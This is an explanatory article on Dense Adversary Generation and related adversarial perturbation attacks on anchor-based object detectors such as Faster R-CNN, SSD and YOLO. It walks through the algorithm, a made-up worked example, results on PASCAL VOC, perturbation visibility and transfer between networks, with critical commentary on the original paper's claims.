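# Dense Adversary Generation and later adversarial attacks on anchor-based object detectors

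## What an attack on an object detector has to change

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "dog" or "car" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars and surveillance systems use detectors. An adversarial attack makes the list wrong by adding a small, computed change to the image that a person would hardly notice. Researchers first built such attacks against image classifiers, which return one label for a whole image. Xie, Wang and colleagues extended them to detectors in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (2017), with a method they named Dense Adversary Generation (DAG). They attacked Faster R-CNN, a detector that starts from thousands of boxes of preset size and shape, known as anchors.

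### Perturbing a classifier

The adversarial perturbation is the change itself, the array of numbers that an attacker adds to the pixel values. Finding one takes the same machinery as training. A training program computes a loss, which is large when the network's answer is wrong, works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and nudges the weights so as to lower it. The attacker leaves the weights alone and does the sum for the pixels instead, this time to push the loss up. The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, which Akhtar and Mian (2018), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, give in one line:

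ρ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, ℓ))

Here x is the image, ℓ its correct label, θ the network's weights, J the loss and ρ the perturbation. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each colour value in the image rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every colour value moves up or down by exactly ε. To a first approximation, the loss then grows by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. That sum has many terms (150,528 for an input of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours), and although each adds very little, they all increase the loss. Kurakin and colleagues found that this single step gave error rates of 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

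Later methods take many small steps, recompute the gradient after each one, and clip the total change at ε. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label replaces ℓ with that label and changes the pixels to lower the loss.

Papers on these attacks commonly measure the size of a perturbation with one of three norms, and a figure for size means little without the norm. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, shifting every pixel by 2 levels gives an L0 of 10,000, an L2 of 200 and an L-infinity of 2, and hardly anybody would see the change. Shifting a single pixel by 200 levels gives the same L2, but an L0 of 1 and an L-infinity of 200, and leaves a visible speck.

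Computing the formula requires the weights θ. An attack that uses them is called white-box, and one made without them is called black-box. Usage varies when the attacker has partial knowledge. Akhtar and Mian say "black-box" when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, while Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, call partial knowledge "grey-box". A common black-box method is to compute the perturbation on a network the attacker has and apply it to the target network. If it still works there, the perturbation is said to transfer. Szegedy and colleagues, who first demonstrated adversarial perturbations, found in the same work that those they computed for one classifier also fooled others.

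### One image through Faster R-CNN

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, built a two-stage detector, one that first proposes boxes and then classifies them. Suppose that the input is a photograph of a dog, rescaled to 1000 by 600 pixels. It passes through these steps:

1. The backbone, a feature-extracting network such as VGG-16, turns the image into a feature map of about 60 by 40 positions, one for every 16 pixels in each direction.
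2. At each position the detector places nine anchors, in three sizes (128, 256 and 512 pixels square, or the same areas) and three shapes (square, wide and tall). That makes roughly 20,000 anchors.
3. The region proposal network (RPN), a few extra layers on top of the feature map, gives every anchor an objectness score, which estimates whether the box holds any object at all, and four offsets that shift and stretch the box to fit.
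4. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes near-duplicates and leaves about 2,000 boxes. At test time the 300 with the highest objectness go forward as proposals.
5. The second stage takes the features inside each proposal from the same feature map, scores the proposal for every class and for "background", and adjusts the box once more. Another round of NMS yields the final list.

The offsets in step 3 are relative to the anchor. A horizontal offset of 0.25 moves the centre of the box by a quarter of the anchor's width. For the width and height, the network outputs the logarithm of the scaling factor. The final boxes can therefore lie almost anywhere, even though the anchors sit on a fixed grid.

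NMS keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose intersection over union (IoU) with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the boxes that remain. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so their IoU is about 0.67. NMS would keep both at the RPN's threshold of 0.7, but would delete the lower-scoring one at a threshold of 0.45.

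### Detectors that skip the proposals

Single-shot detectors do all of this in one pass. *SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) keeps the anchors, renamed "default boxes", and spreads them over several feature maps, with fine maps for small objects and coarse ones for large objects. It uses 8,732 boxes for an input of 300 by 300 pixels. SSD directly outputs a score for every class in every box, along with the four offsets, whereas the RPN scores each box only as "object or not". It then drops boxes with scores under 0.01, applies NMS to each class separately at an IoU of 0.45, and keeps the 200 highest-scoring detections.

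The first YOLO has no anchors. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell directly outputs the coordinates of two boxes, 98 in total across the grid, and one set of class probabilities for the cell. Each box also has a confidence score, trained to approximate the probability that an object is there multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one. The final score is the product of this confidence and the class probability. A box with a confidence of 0.8 in a cell with a 0.9 probability of "dog" scores 0.72, and an attacker can suppress it by lowering either factor. NMS matters less here than in other detectors, adding 2 to 3 points of accuracy.

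A year later, YOLO adopted anchors. *YOLO9000* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2016) describes the second version, in which every anchor has its own objectness score and class probabilities. Switching to anchors hardly changed accuracy, but it raised the share of real objects that the detector found from 81% to 88%. The finished model has five anchors at each position of a 13 by 13 grid, or 845 boxes. A later version has three anchors per cell on three grids, of 52, 26 and 13 cells a side. This gives 10,647 boxes, the number in the title of *YOLO – You only look 10647 times* (2022).

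### Anchor-free detectors

An anchor-free detector locates objects without preset boxes. The idea is about as old as Faster R-CNN. The first YOLO was anchor-free, and so was DenseBox (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2015), a detector for faces and cars in which each position of the output map predicts a score and its distances to the corners of a box. In the years around DAG, though, anchors were the standard choice, and YOLO switched to them too.

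The design became common with three detectors from 2018 and 2019. Law and Deng (2018), in *CornerNet*, complained that anchor-based detectors needed enormous numbers of boxes, more than 100,000 in the single-shot detector RetinaNet, and that people chose their sizes and shapes by rule of thumb. CornerNet finds the top-left and bottom-right corners of objects and pairs them up. FCOS (2019) outputs, at each position inside an object, the distances to the four sides of its box, as *Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection* (2020) explains. CenterNet, by Zhou, Wang and Krähenbühl (2019), in *Objects as Points*, finds the centre of each object as a peak in a heatmap. (There is another detector of that name from the same month: *CenterNet* (2019) extends CornerNet's pair of points to a triplet.)

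The anchor-free detectors DenseBox and FCOS still use NMS to remove duplicates, whereas Zhou and colleagues' CenterNet just keeps the local peaks. The line between anchor-based and anchor-free detectors isn't entirely sharp, since Zhou and colleagues describe a centre point as "a single shape-agnostic anchor".

### How a detector can fail, and how to score it

A classifier can only give the wrong label. A detector has more ways to go wrong:

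- It can miss an object that is there.
- It can invent one that isn't.
- It can find the object and mislabel it.
- It can label the object correctly and misplace the box.

These failures correspond fairly closely to the parts of the training loss. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) writes that loss as the sum of an objectness term, a box position term and a class term. Lowering objectness makes objects vanish, raising it fabricates them, and attacking the class term causes mislabelling. Attacks on position alone are rarer, though Winter and colleagues list one, ShiftAttack, that only moves the boxes. They also list a side effect outside the four failures, in which an attack fabricates so many objects that NMS becomes slow. Many attacks don't target a particular failure and can cause any mixture of them.

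Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all the detector's boxes for that class by confidence. On the PASCAL VOC benchmark, which has 20 classes, a box counts as correct if its IoU with a real object of the class is at least 0.5. The evaluator goes down the ranking and tracks precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) against recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision is the mean precision over evenly spaced levels of recall, and mAP is the mean of average precision over classes. The COCO benchmark also averages over stricter IoU thresholds.

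Suppose that a test set contains two dogs and the detector returns three "dog" boxes: a correct one at 0.9, a false one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.7. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and two thirds after that, so the average precision is about 0.83. If an attack hides the second dog, the average precision drops to 0.5. If the attack adds a false box at 0.6, nothing changes, because both dogs rank above it. mAP therefore reliably falls when objects are missed, but invented objects lower it only when they outrank real detections. Small displacements don't affect it either. The two boxes with an IoU of 0.67 would count as a match on PASCAL VOC, but a shift of 40 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.43, which counts as both a false box and a missed object.

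For orientation, these are accuracies on unattacked images, as Redmon and Farhadi list them for the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set:

| Detector | Boxes scored per image | Proposal stage | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (VGG-16) | about 20,000 anchors, then up to 300 proposals | yes | 73.2 |
| SSD, 300 × 300 input | 8,732 | no | 74.3 |
| YOLO, first version | 98 | no | 63.4 |
| YOLOv2, 416 × 416 input | 845 | no | 76.8 |

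A successful attack brings such a figure down, ideally to near zero.

### Why detection is harder to attack

The most obvious difficulty is the number of targets. Two opposite corners determine a box, and each corner can be any pixel, so an image of K pixels has on the order of K² possible boxes. A typical 500 by 375 PASCAL VOC image has 187,500 pixels and nearly nine billion possible boxes. Xie and colleagues use this to explain why detection is harder to attack than semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel and so has only K targets.

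The K² figure overstates the problem somewhat, since no detector scores nine billion boxes. Faster R-CNN scores thousands. But the offsets can move a box almost anywhere, so an attack that works on 300 particular boxes may still fail on another a few pixels to the left.

One correct box that survives the attack is enough for the object to be detected. Detectors produce duplicates by design. In training SSD, Liu and colleagues label every default box whose IoU with an object exceeds 0.5 as a match, so the network learns to give several overlapping boxes high scores for the same dog. NMS normally removes the duplicates. If three boxes around the dog score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, NMS keeps the first and deletes the others. If an attack ruins the first two, they no longer suppress the third, which then appears in the output as a correct detection. Changing the first two to "cat" doesn't help either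 where NMS works class by class, as it does in SSD, because a "cat" box can't suppress a "dog" box.

In an experiment unrelated to attacks, Ren and colleagues removed the RPN's objectness scores at test time and passed on randomly chosen proposals instead of the top-ranked ones. With 100 proposals, mAP fell from 55.1% to 44.6%, but with 1,000 it fell only from 56.3% to 55.8%. An attacker who only scrambled the ranking would therefore barely reduce mAP, provided that enough proposals still reached the second stage.

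Attacking a two-stage detector also poses a problem that doesn't arise in classification, because the perturbation can change which proposals the attacker has to get misclassified. Xie and colleagues first tried to make the second stage misclassify the proposals that the RPN had generated for the clean image. But when they fed the perturbed image back in, the RPN could generate different proposals, which the network could still classify correctly. Ren and colleagues note that the usual way of training the two stages together treats the proposals as fixed and ignores how their coordinates depend on the image. An attacker who reuses that gradient computation therefore learns how the scores of the current boxes respond to the pixels, but not which boxes will replace them. NMS adds to the problem because it is hard to differentiate.

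To adapt an attack on classifiers to an object detector, an attacker has to change which outputs the loss includes and which boxes it sums over. Chow and colleagues conclude from the complexity of detection that attack techniques for classifiers "are not applicable" to detectors. That seems too strong, since their own attacks take the same kind of signed gradient steps as the iterative attacks on classifiers. The detector's architecture even helps the attacker somewhat, because all 20,000 anchors of Faster R-CNN use one feature map, and a perturbation that distorts the map affects every box that depends on it.

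### What existed in early 2017

When Xie and colleagues wrote their paper, work on attacking classifiers already included the fast gradient sign method, a procedure for finding the smallest perturbation that changes a label, "universal" perturbations that work on almost any image, networks trained to generate perturbations, and adversarial examples in the physical world. Other researchers had found that perturbations transferred better when they were computed on several networks at once.

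There was much less work on tasks other than classification. Xie and colleagues cite two concurrent works on semantic segmentation, both using the Cityscapes dataset of street scenes. One showed that adversarial examples exist for segmentation, and the other showed that universal perturbations do too. Segmentation, like detection, has many simultaneous targets, but its targets are fixed. The perturbed image has the same pixels to label as the original, and a correct label on one pixel doesn't make up for a wrong label on its neighbour. For object detection, Xie and colleagues knew of no earlier systematic study on a large dataset.

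## How Dense Adversary Generation works

Dense Adversary Generation treats detection as many classification problems that share one image. The second stage of Faster R-CNN gives every proposal a score for every class, so an attacker can compute the image change that would push each proposal toward a wrong label, as in an attack on a classifier, and add these changes together. The perturbation starts at zero and grows in small steps until every targeted proposal has a wrong label. Xie and colleagues run the same algorithm on segmentation networks, with pixels in place of proposals.

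### Targets, wrong labels and the loss

The attacker first makes a list of targets, t₁ to t_N, from proposals that the RPN generates for the clean image. This list stays the same throughout the attack. In an attack on a classifier, the only target would be the whole image. Each target tₙ has a true label ℓₙ, the class of the object it covers.

Each target also needs a wrong label, ℓ′ₙ. For each image, DAG draws one random permutation of the classes in which no class maps to itself, and uses it to assign every target's wrong label. If the permutation maps "dog" to "sheep", every proposal on every dog in the image gets the wrong label "sheep". Drawing a separate wrong label for each proposal would presumably make the attack harder, because neighbouring proposals share most of their pixels and one might be pushed towards "sheep" while the next is pushed towards "bus".

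Xie and colleagues add the background as a twenty-first class to PASCAL VOC's 20 object classes. The permutation that assigns wrong labels includes "background" and can't map any class to itself, so exactly one object class per image gets "background" as its wrong label. If the attack succeeds, the detector misses objects of that class and mislabels objects of the other 19.

The loss adds up the lead that the true class has over the wrong one:

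L = Σₙ [ f(x, tₙ, ℓₙ) − f(x, tₙ, ℓ′ₙ) ]

Here x is the image and f(x, t, ℓ) is the network's score for class ℓ on target t. The attacker can lower L by reducing the true class's score, raising the wrong class's score, or doing both.

These are the raw scores, which the network would normally pass through the softmax function to get probabilities. DAG's use of raw scores matters because softmax flattens out when the network is confident. If a proposal has a "dog" probability of 0.999, a small change in the raw "dog" score changes that probability by only about a thousandth as much (0.999 × 0.001). An attack on the probabilities would therefore get almost no signal from the most confident proposals, which most need attacking. In *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note that DAG could also use probabilities, but that attacks on raw scores tend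 to do much better in some cases, such as against networks defended by distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks.

### The active set and the size of a step

The loss has no lower limit. An attacker who simply minimised it could go on making one misclassified proposal more and more wrong, while another kept its correct label. DAG avoids this by recomputing, before each step, the active set: the targets whose highest-scoring class is still the true one. Only these contribute to the next change in the image:

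g = Σ over active targets of [ ∇ₓ f(x, tₙ, ℓ′ₙ) − ∇ₓ f(x, tₙ, ℓₙ) ]

Each bracket is the direction in pixel space that raises the wrong class's score and lowers the true class's score fastest for that target. The sum is a compromise between all the targets that still need changing. *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* (Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed, 2022) describes this as a form of greedy algorithm, since each step deals only with the targets that are still unsolved. Xie and colleagues note that the method also needs less computation as the active set shrinks.

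DAG then rescales the sum so that its largest entry is 0.5, on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and adds the result to the image:

step = 0.5 · g / ‖g‖∞

Unlike the fast gradient sign method, DAG keeps the proportions of the gradient. If the colour value with the largest gradient moves by 0.5, one with a tenth of that gradient moves by only 0.05, so the perturbation is concentrated where the gradients are large. Xie and colleagues rescale the gradient for numerical stability. Rescaling also keeps the largest change in each step the same, whether a thousand proposals are still correctly classified or only one.

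The loop ends when the active set is empty, or after 150 steps for detection and 200 for segmentation. The perturbation ρ is the sum of all the steps. DAG then clips the pixel values of the attacked image to the range from 0 to 255. Clipping could damage the perturbation, but Xie and colleagues saw little effect because the pixel changes are so small.

### Two steps with invented numbers

The following example is made up. Suppose that an image has just three brightness values, and that the attacker has three proposals. Proposals 1 and 2 cover a dog, proposal 3 covers a car, and the permutation sends "dog" to "sheep" and "car" to "sofa". At the start, the scores are:

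| Proposal | True class | Wrong class | Lead of the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog, 5.2 | sheep, 4.0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | dog, 5.0 | sheep, 3.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | car, 4.4 | sofa, 3.0 | 1.4 |

All three proposals are active. Suppose the bracket in the formula for g is (3, 1, −2) for proposal 1, (1, 1, 0) for proposal 2 and (0, −1, 2) for proposal 3. Brightening the first pixel by one level would then cut the lead of "dog" on proposal 1 by 3. The numbers are held constant here to keep the arithmetic short, but a real attack recomputes them at every step.

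In step 1, the sum is (4, 1, 0). Its largest entry is 4, so DAG divides the sum by 8, and the step is (0.5, 0.125, 0). The lead on proposal 1 falls by 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.125 = 1.625, from 1.2 to −0.425. The detector now labels proposal 1 "sheep", so the proposal leaves the active set. The lead on proposal 2 falls to 0.475. The lead on proposal 3 rises slightly, to 1.525, because brightening the second pixel helps "car".

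**Step 2.** Only proposals 2 and 3 still count. Their sum is (1, 0, 2), so the step is (0.25, 0, 0.5). The lead falls to 0.225 on proposal 2 and drops by 1 to 0.525 on proposal 3. In step 1, proposals 1 and 3 pulled the third pixel in opposite directions and cancelled out. Proposal 1 no longer counts, so the attack can now reduce the lead on the car.

After two steps the perturbation is (0.75, 0.125, 0.5), and two of the three proposals are still active. Proposal 1 has moved back toward "dog", from −0.425 to −0.175, because of the change to the third pixel. A third step like the second would flip the other two proposals, but it would also return proposal 1 to "dog", with a lead of 0.075. Proposal 1 would then rejoin the active set, because DAG checks every target at each step and succeeds only when all of them are wrong at the same time.

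### Whether DAG is a targeted attack

Surveys disagree about whether DAG is a targeted attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong answer, or an untargeted one, in which any wrong answer will do. Wiyatno and colleagues call it targeted, as do Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), lists it as untargeted.

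DAG is targeted in one respect and untargeted in another. The gradient pushes each proposal towards one particular wrong class, but a proposal leaves the active set as soon as any wrong class scores higher than the true one. If the push towards "sheep" happens to put "cat" on top, DAG counts the proposal as done. Xie and colleagues write that the loop ends when all targets "are predicted as desired", but their formula for the active set only requires that no target keeps its true label. "Untargeted" describes the detection experiments better, because the wrong classes come from a random permutation and the attacker doesn't care which one results.

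The attacker can also choose the wrong labels by hand. Xie and colleagues used DAG this way to make a "fooling" image for a segmentation network. People can't recognise anything in it, but the network labels parts of it as an aeroplane and a bus.

### Choosing the proposals

The algorithm's guarantees cover only the proposals on its list, but the RPN may generate different ones for the perturbed image. Xie and colleagues therefore fill the original list with proposals so densely spaced that a new box will probably lie very close to an old one.

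Dense Adversary Generation raises the RPN's NMS threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 when collecting targets. NMS then deletes fewer near-duplicates, and the average number of proposals per image rises from about 300 to about 3,000. The surviving proposals can also lie closer together. For example, if two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels are offset horizontally by d pixels, their IoU is (100 − d)/(100 + d). At a threshold of 0.70, NMS deletes the lower-scoring box if the offset is 17 pixels or less, while at 0.90 it does so only if the offset is 5 pixels or less.

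The method relies on errors spreading between neighbouring boxes. Two boxes a few pixels apart use nearly the same part of the feature map, so a perturbation that makes the detector label one as a sheep will probably do the same to the other. Xie and colleagues call this a heuristic and support it with experiments but no proof.

Not all of the 3,000 proposals become targets. DAG keeps a proposal only if it meets two conditions:

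- Its IoU with the closest real object is greater than 0.1.
- The detector's confidence in that object's class, for this proposal, is greater than 0.1.

Both thresholds are low. A box of 100 by 100 pixels that lies 80 pixels to the side of a dog of the same size has an IoU of 0.11 with it and passes the first condition, though it covers only a fifth of the dog. If the detector gives "dog" a confidence of 0.15 for that box, the box becomes a target. Boxes on empty background do not become targets. To apply these conditions, the attacker needs to know where the real objects are and what they are. For a new photograph, the attacker would have to label it by hand or trust the detector's output on the clean version.

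If a proposal meets both conditions for several objects, as can happen when two dogs stand side by side, it takes its label from the object with which it has the highest IoU. Wiyatno and colleagues instead say that if several proposals on the same object qualify, DAG considers only the one with the largest IoU. This is probably a misreading, because keeping only one target per object would defeat the purpose of collecting 3,000 proposals.

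The attack leaves targets with the true label "background" unchanged "for implementation simplicity", according to a footnote in the DAG paper. This makes little difference for detection, because the two conditions have already removed such proposals. It does show a limit of the attack, which aims to mislabel real objects and makes no deliberate attempt to create detections where no object exists. DAG's loss also excludes the objectness scores and box offsets. Nguyen and colleagues' table of the components that each attack targets lists only the class confidence score for DAG.

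To test whether density matters, Xie and colleagues computed a set of perturbations at each of several NMS thresholds, using a Faster R-CNN with the small ZFNet backbone. They then measured the mAP of that detector and of a second one of the same design trained on more data. On both, mAP fell as the threshold rose, so denser proposals gave a stronger attack.

A longer list may improve the attack partly through a larger perturbation and partly through denser coverage. Xie and colleagues also found that the attack takes more steps when the list is longer, and every extra step adds to the perturbation. Comparing the settings at equal perturbation size would separate the two effects.

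### Results on the attacked detectors

Xie and colleagues ran white-box attacks on four versions of Faster R-CNN, each combining one of two backbones with one of two training sets. They used all 4,952 images of the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set. The "shuffled" column gives the results of a control experiment described below.

| Backbone | Training data | Clean mAP (%) | mAP under DAG (%) | mAP, shuffled perturbation (%) |
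|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

All four detectors lose more than 90% of their accuracy. Segmentation networks lose about as much. Xie and colleagues found that the networks' mean IoU, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, falls from 48–67% to about 4%. A perturbation computed on one detector does much less damage to a detector with a different backbone.

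DAG finds a perturbation that makes the detector misclassify every target on its list on more than 99% of images, so if the detector had to classify only those targets, mAP would be almost zero. The few per cent mAP that remains probably comes mostly from boxes that were never on the list. Some are new proposals on the perturbed image that lie too far from any target. Others may be proposals that DAG discarded because their confidence was below 0.1, and that score higher after the perturbation. The low remaining mAP is the best evidence that the dense target list is effective.

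Xie and colleagues also observe that detectors trained on more data are often more sensitive to the attack. With both backbones, the detector trained on the larger set scores higher before the attack but lower after it. Two pairs of networks are weak evidence for a general rule, but they are some evidence against the hope that more ordinary training data would make a detector more robust.

### What the shuffling control proves

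To test whether any noise of the same strength would confuse the detector, Xie and colleagues randomly rearranged the rows and columns of each perturbation and added the shuffled version to the clean image. They did this three times and averaged the results. Shuffling changes only the arrangement of the numbers in a perturbation, so its L0, L2 and L-infinity norms stay the same.

The shuffled perturbations had almost no effect. The largest drop was 0.46 points, for the VGG-16 detector trained on VOC 2007, which lost 63 points to the unshuffled version. This shows that the detectors tolerate noise of this strength well, and that the attack works because of where DAG places each change.

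The control experiment varies the perturbation's spatial arrangement and holds its magnitude constant. It shows that the arrangement is necessary, but not how large the perturbation must be. Xie and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the spatial structure matters "instead of its magnitude". The same pattern at a tenth of the magnitude might well have no effect.

Shuffling rows and columns also doesn't show which aspect of the arrangement matters, because it does at least three things at once. It breaks up the fine texture of the perturbation, destroys the match between that texture and the edges and surfaces of the photograph, and moves strong changes away from the objects. Perhaps the right kind of texture would fool the detector on any image, as "universal" perturbations fool classifiers, or perhaps each perturbation works only on its own photograph. Sliding the whole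 perturbation sideways by 50 pixels, or adding it to a different photograph, would keep the texture but lose the match, which would help distinguish these possibilities.

### How many steps it takes

DAG rarely reaches its limit of 150 steps. On average, it needed 47.05 steps for the ZFNet detector trained on VOC 2007 and 41.42 for the VGG-16 detector trained on the same data. The set of active targets shrinks quickly in the early steps, and fewer than 1% of images still have active targets at the limit. Xie and colleagues report that the perturbation is usable even on those images.

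The step counts don't clearly support Xie and colleagues' view that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation networks. The segmentation networks took 31.78 steps to defeat with an AlexNet backbone and 54.02 with VGG-16. With VGG-16, the detector took fewer steps than the segmentation network.

One likely reason is that DAG attacks at most a few thousand boxes per image, while a photograph can easily contain tens of thousands of pixels to mislabel, even excluding the background.

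For segmentation, Rony and colleagues found that the convergence condition in the code Xie and colleagues released requires only 99% of the pixels to be wrong, whereas the published algorithm requires all of them to be. They explain that the stricter condition is rarely met on large street scenes, even after hundreds of steps. Their remark is about pixels, so it doesn't affect the step counts for detection.

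### How visible the perturbation is

Xie and colleagues measure what they call perceptibility:

p = √( (1/K) Σₖ ‖ρₖ‖² )

K is the number of pixels and ρₖ is the change to the three colour values of pixel k, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is the L2 norm with the image size averaged out, so it gives the typical change per pixel. Averaged over the test set, the results for the four detectors are:

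| Backbone | Training data | Perceptibility | In brightness levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 | 0.0024 | 0.61 |
| ZFNet | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 0.0027 | 0.69 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 | 0.0015 | 0.38 |
| VGG-16 | VOC 2007 and 2012 | 0.0017 | 0.43 |

The typical change is less than one brightness level, far too small to see. The values for segmentation are similar, from 0.0025 to 0.0030.

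Such small averages don't quite guarantee that the perturbation is imperceptible, although Xie and colleagues write that they do. In a 500 by 375 image, a perceptibility of 0.0015 could result from changing about 270 colour values by 10 levels each and leaving the rest unchanged. Because DAG concentrates its changes, the largest change matters as well as the average. Xie and colleagues report a largest change of less than 10 levels for the example image that opens their paper. That is close to the limits of 8 or 10 levels that later researchers commonly set, and the printed images do look unchanged.

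DAG itself sets no such limit. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) describes DAG's perturbations as able to grow without bounds. The cap on the number of steps does impose a bound, because 150 steps of at most 0.5 can't move any colour value by more than 75 levels, but a change of 75 levels would be easy to see. At the average of 41 steps for the VGG-16 detector, the maximum change is about 21 levels. In practice, the perturbations stay small because the attack usually succeeds early and then stops.

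A typical change of 0.38 levels is a practical problem because ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers. The average squared change per colour value is 0.38²/3, or about 0.05. Any value that moves by half a level or more has a squared change of at least 0.25, so at most a fifth of the values can move that far. In an image with this perceptibility, rounding the values to save the file would therefore erase at least four fifths of the changes. The larger changes would survive, and they may account for most of the attack's effect. DAG clips its output but doesn't round it, and Rony and colleagues note that none of the attacks they tested, including DAG, produces a valid 8-bit image. JPEG compression disrupts fine patterns even more than rounding does.

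The perturbations are also larger than necessary, at least on segmentation networks. DAG keeps adding gradients until it succeeds and never removes any unnecessary changes. Rony and colleagues compared it with their own attack, which searches for the perturbation with the smallest L-infinity norm. On a standard segmentation network and PASCAL VOC images, the median peak change was 5.2 to 5.7 levels for DAG and 0.32 for their attack. On street scenes, it was about 6 levels for DAG and 0.24 for theirs. DAG is faster, needing an average of 63 passes through the network with the larger of two step sizes, while the other attack always used all 500 passes allowed.

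In the same experiments, Rony and colleagues also tried maximum step sizes of 0.26 and 0.77 levels, on either side of the original 0.5. The smaller step gave slightly smaller perturbations on most images, but took 155 passes on average and sometimes ran out of time. They counted each failure as a peak change of 255 levels, and on one recent network failures were common enough to raise the average from 9 levels to 54. A step of 0.5 seems a sensible compromise, though they tested no detectors.

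To compare DAG with other attacks at equal strength, researchers have to add their own limit on the size of its perturbation. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran DAG for up to 200 steps and then clipped the perturbation so that no pixel value changed by more than 8 levels. They used it as one of ten attacks on networks trained to resist perturbations, and kept the most damaging result for each image. No attack was the best against every network.

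## How far DAG's perturbations transfer to other networks

Xie and colleagues tested how well DAG works as a black-box attack by using perturbations from one network to attack others. They varied the training data, architecture and task.

### The same architecture with other training data

DAG's perturbations transfer most easily to a second detector of the same design. All mAP figures here are percentages on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, and the last column repeats the white-box result for comparison.

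| Backbone | Perturbation from detector trained on | Attacked detector trained on | Clean mAP | mAP after transfer | mAP under its own perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet | 2007 | 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 22.15 | 1.95 |
| ZFNet | 2007 and 2012 | 2007 | 58.70 | 13.14 | 3.61 |
| VGG-16 | 2007 | 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 48.05 | 3.36 |
| VGG-16 | 2007 and 2012 | 2007 | 69.14 | 31.84 | 5.92 |

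The larger training set contains the smaller one, so the detectors in each pair learned partly from the same photographs. To check whether this explains the transfer, Xie and colleagues also tried a ZFNet detector trained only on the 2012 validation images. Perturbations still transferred between this detector and the 2007 one, although the two shared no training photographs. Those made on the 2007 detector cut the 2012 detector's mAP from 56.03% to 25.40%, and those made on the 2012 detector cut the 2007 detector's from 58.70% to 30.41%.

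Shared starting weights may matter more than a shared design. Detectors of this period normally started from a backbone already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so two ZFNet detectors probably have similar weights as well as the same design. In *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018) trained three segmentation networks of one design from different initial weights, then used DAG to make each network output a picture of Hello Kitty. The attack gave at least 96% of the pixels the intended label on the target network, but it rarely transferred to the other two. Attacks did transfer well between classifiers of the same design.

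That result doesn't directly contradict the table, because Xiao and colleagues looked for the attacker's chosen picture in the output, which is a much stricter test than a fall in accuracy. A perturbation could ruin the second network's output without making it show Hello Kitty. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a shared design is enough for perturbations to transfer.

### Another architecture

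DAG's perturbations lose most of their effect on a detector with a different backbone. Perturbations from the ZFNet version of Faster R-CNN trained on VOC 2007 lower the mAP of the corresponding VGG-16 version only from 69.14% to 66.01%. The backbone is the only major difference between the two detectors. VGG-16 perturbations lower the ZFNet detector's mAP from 58.70% to 56.41%.

Xie and colleagues also attacked R-FCN, another two-stage detector, with the much deeper ResNet-101 as its backbone. The same ZFNet perturbations reduced its mAP from 78.06% to 75.87%. The most effective single perturbation, from the VGG-16 detector with the larger training set, reduced it to 72.78%.

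Xie and colleagues conclude that perturbations "are closely related to the architecture of the network". Their segmentation results suggest that the backbone matters most. They generated perturbations on FCN, a basic segmentation network, with a VGG-16 backbone and applied them to DeepLab, a more elaborate network. The perturbations cut DeepLab's mean IoU from 70.72% to 45.16% when it also used VGG-16, but only from 76.11% to 73.98% when it used ResNet-101. The larger drop is what one would expect if the backbone matters most, although Xie and colleagues present it as an exception to weak transfer between architectures.

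### Another task

A detector and a segmentation network can also share a backbone. For this comparison, Xie and colleagues used 687 images from the VOC 2012 segmentation validation set, after removing any the networks had trained on. The table gives mAP for the detector and mean IoU for the segmentation network, both of which use VGG-16.

| Source of the perturbation | VGG-16 detector (mAP, %) | VGG-16 segmentation network (mean IoU, %) |
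|---|---|---|
| None | 68.88 | 54.87 |
| Same task, different backbone | 66.63 | 54.08 |
| Different task, same backbone | 56.33 | 43.06 |
| Different task, different backbone | 68.62 | 51.94 |

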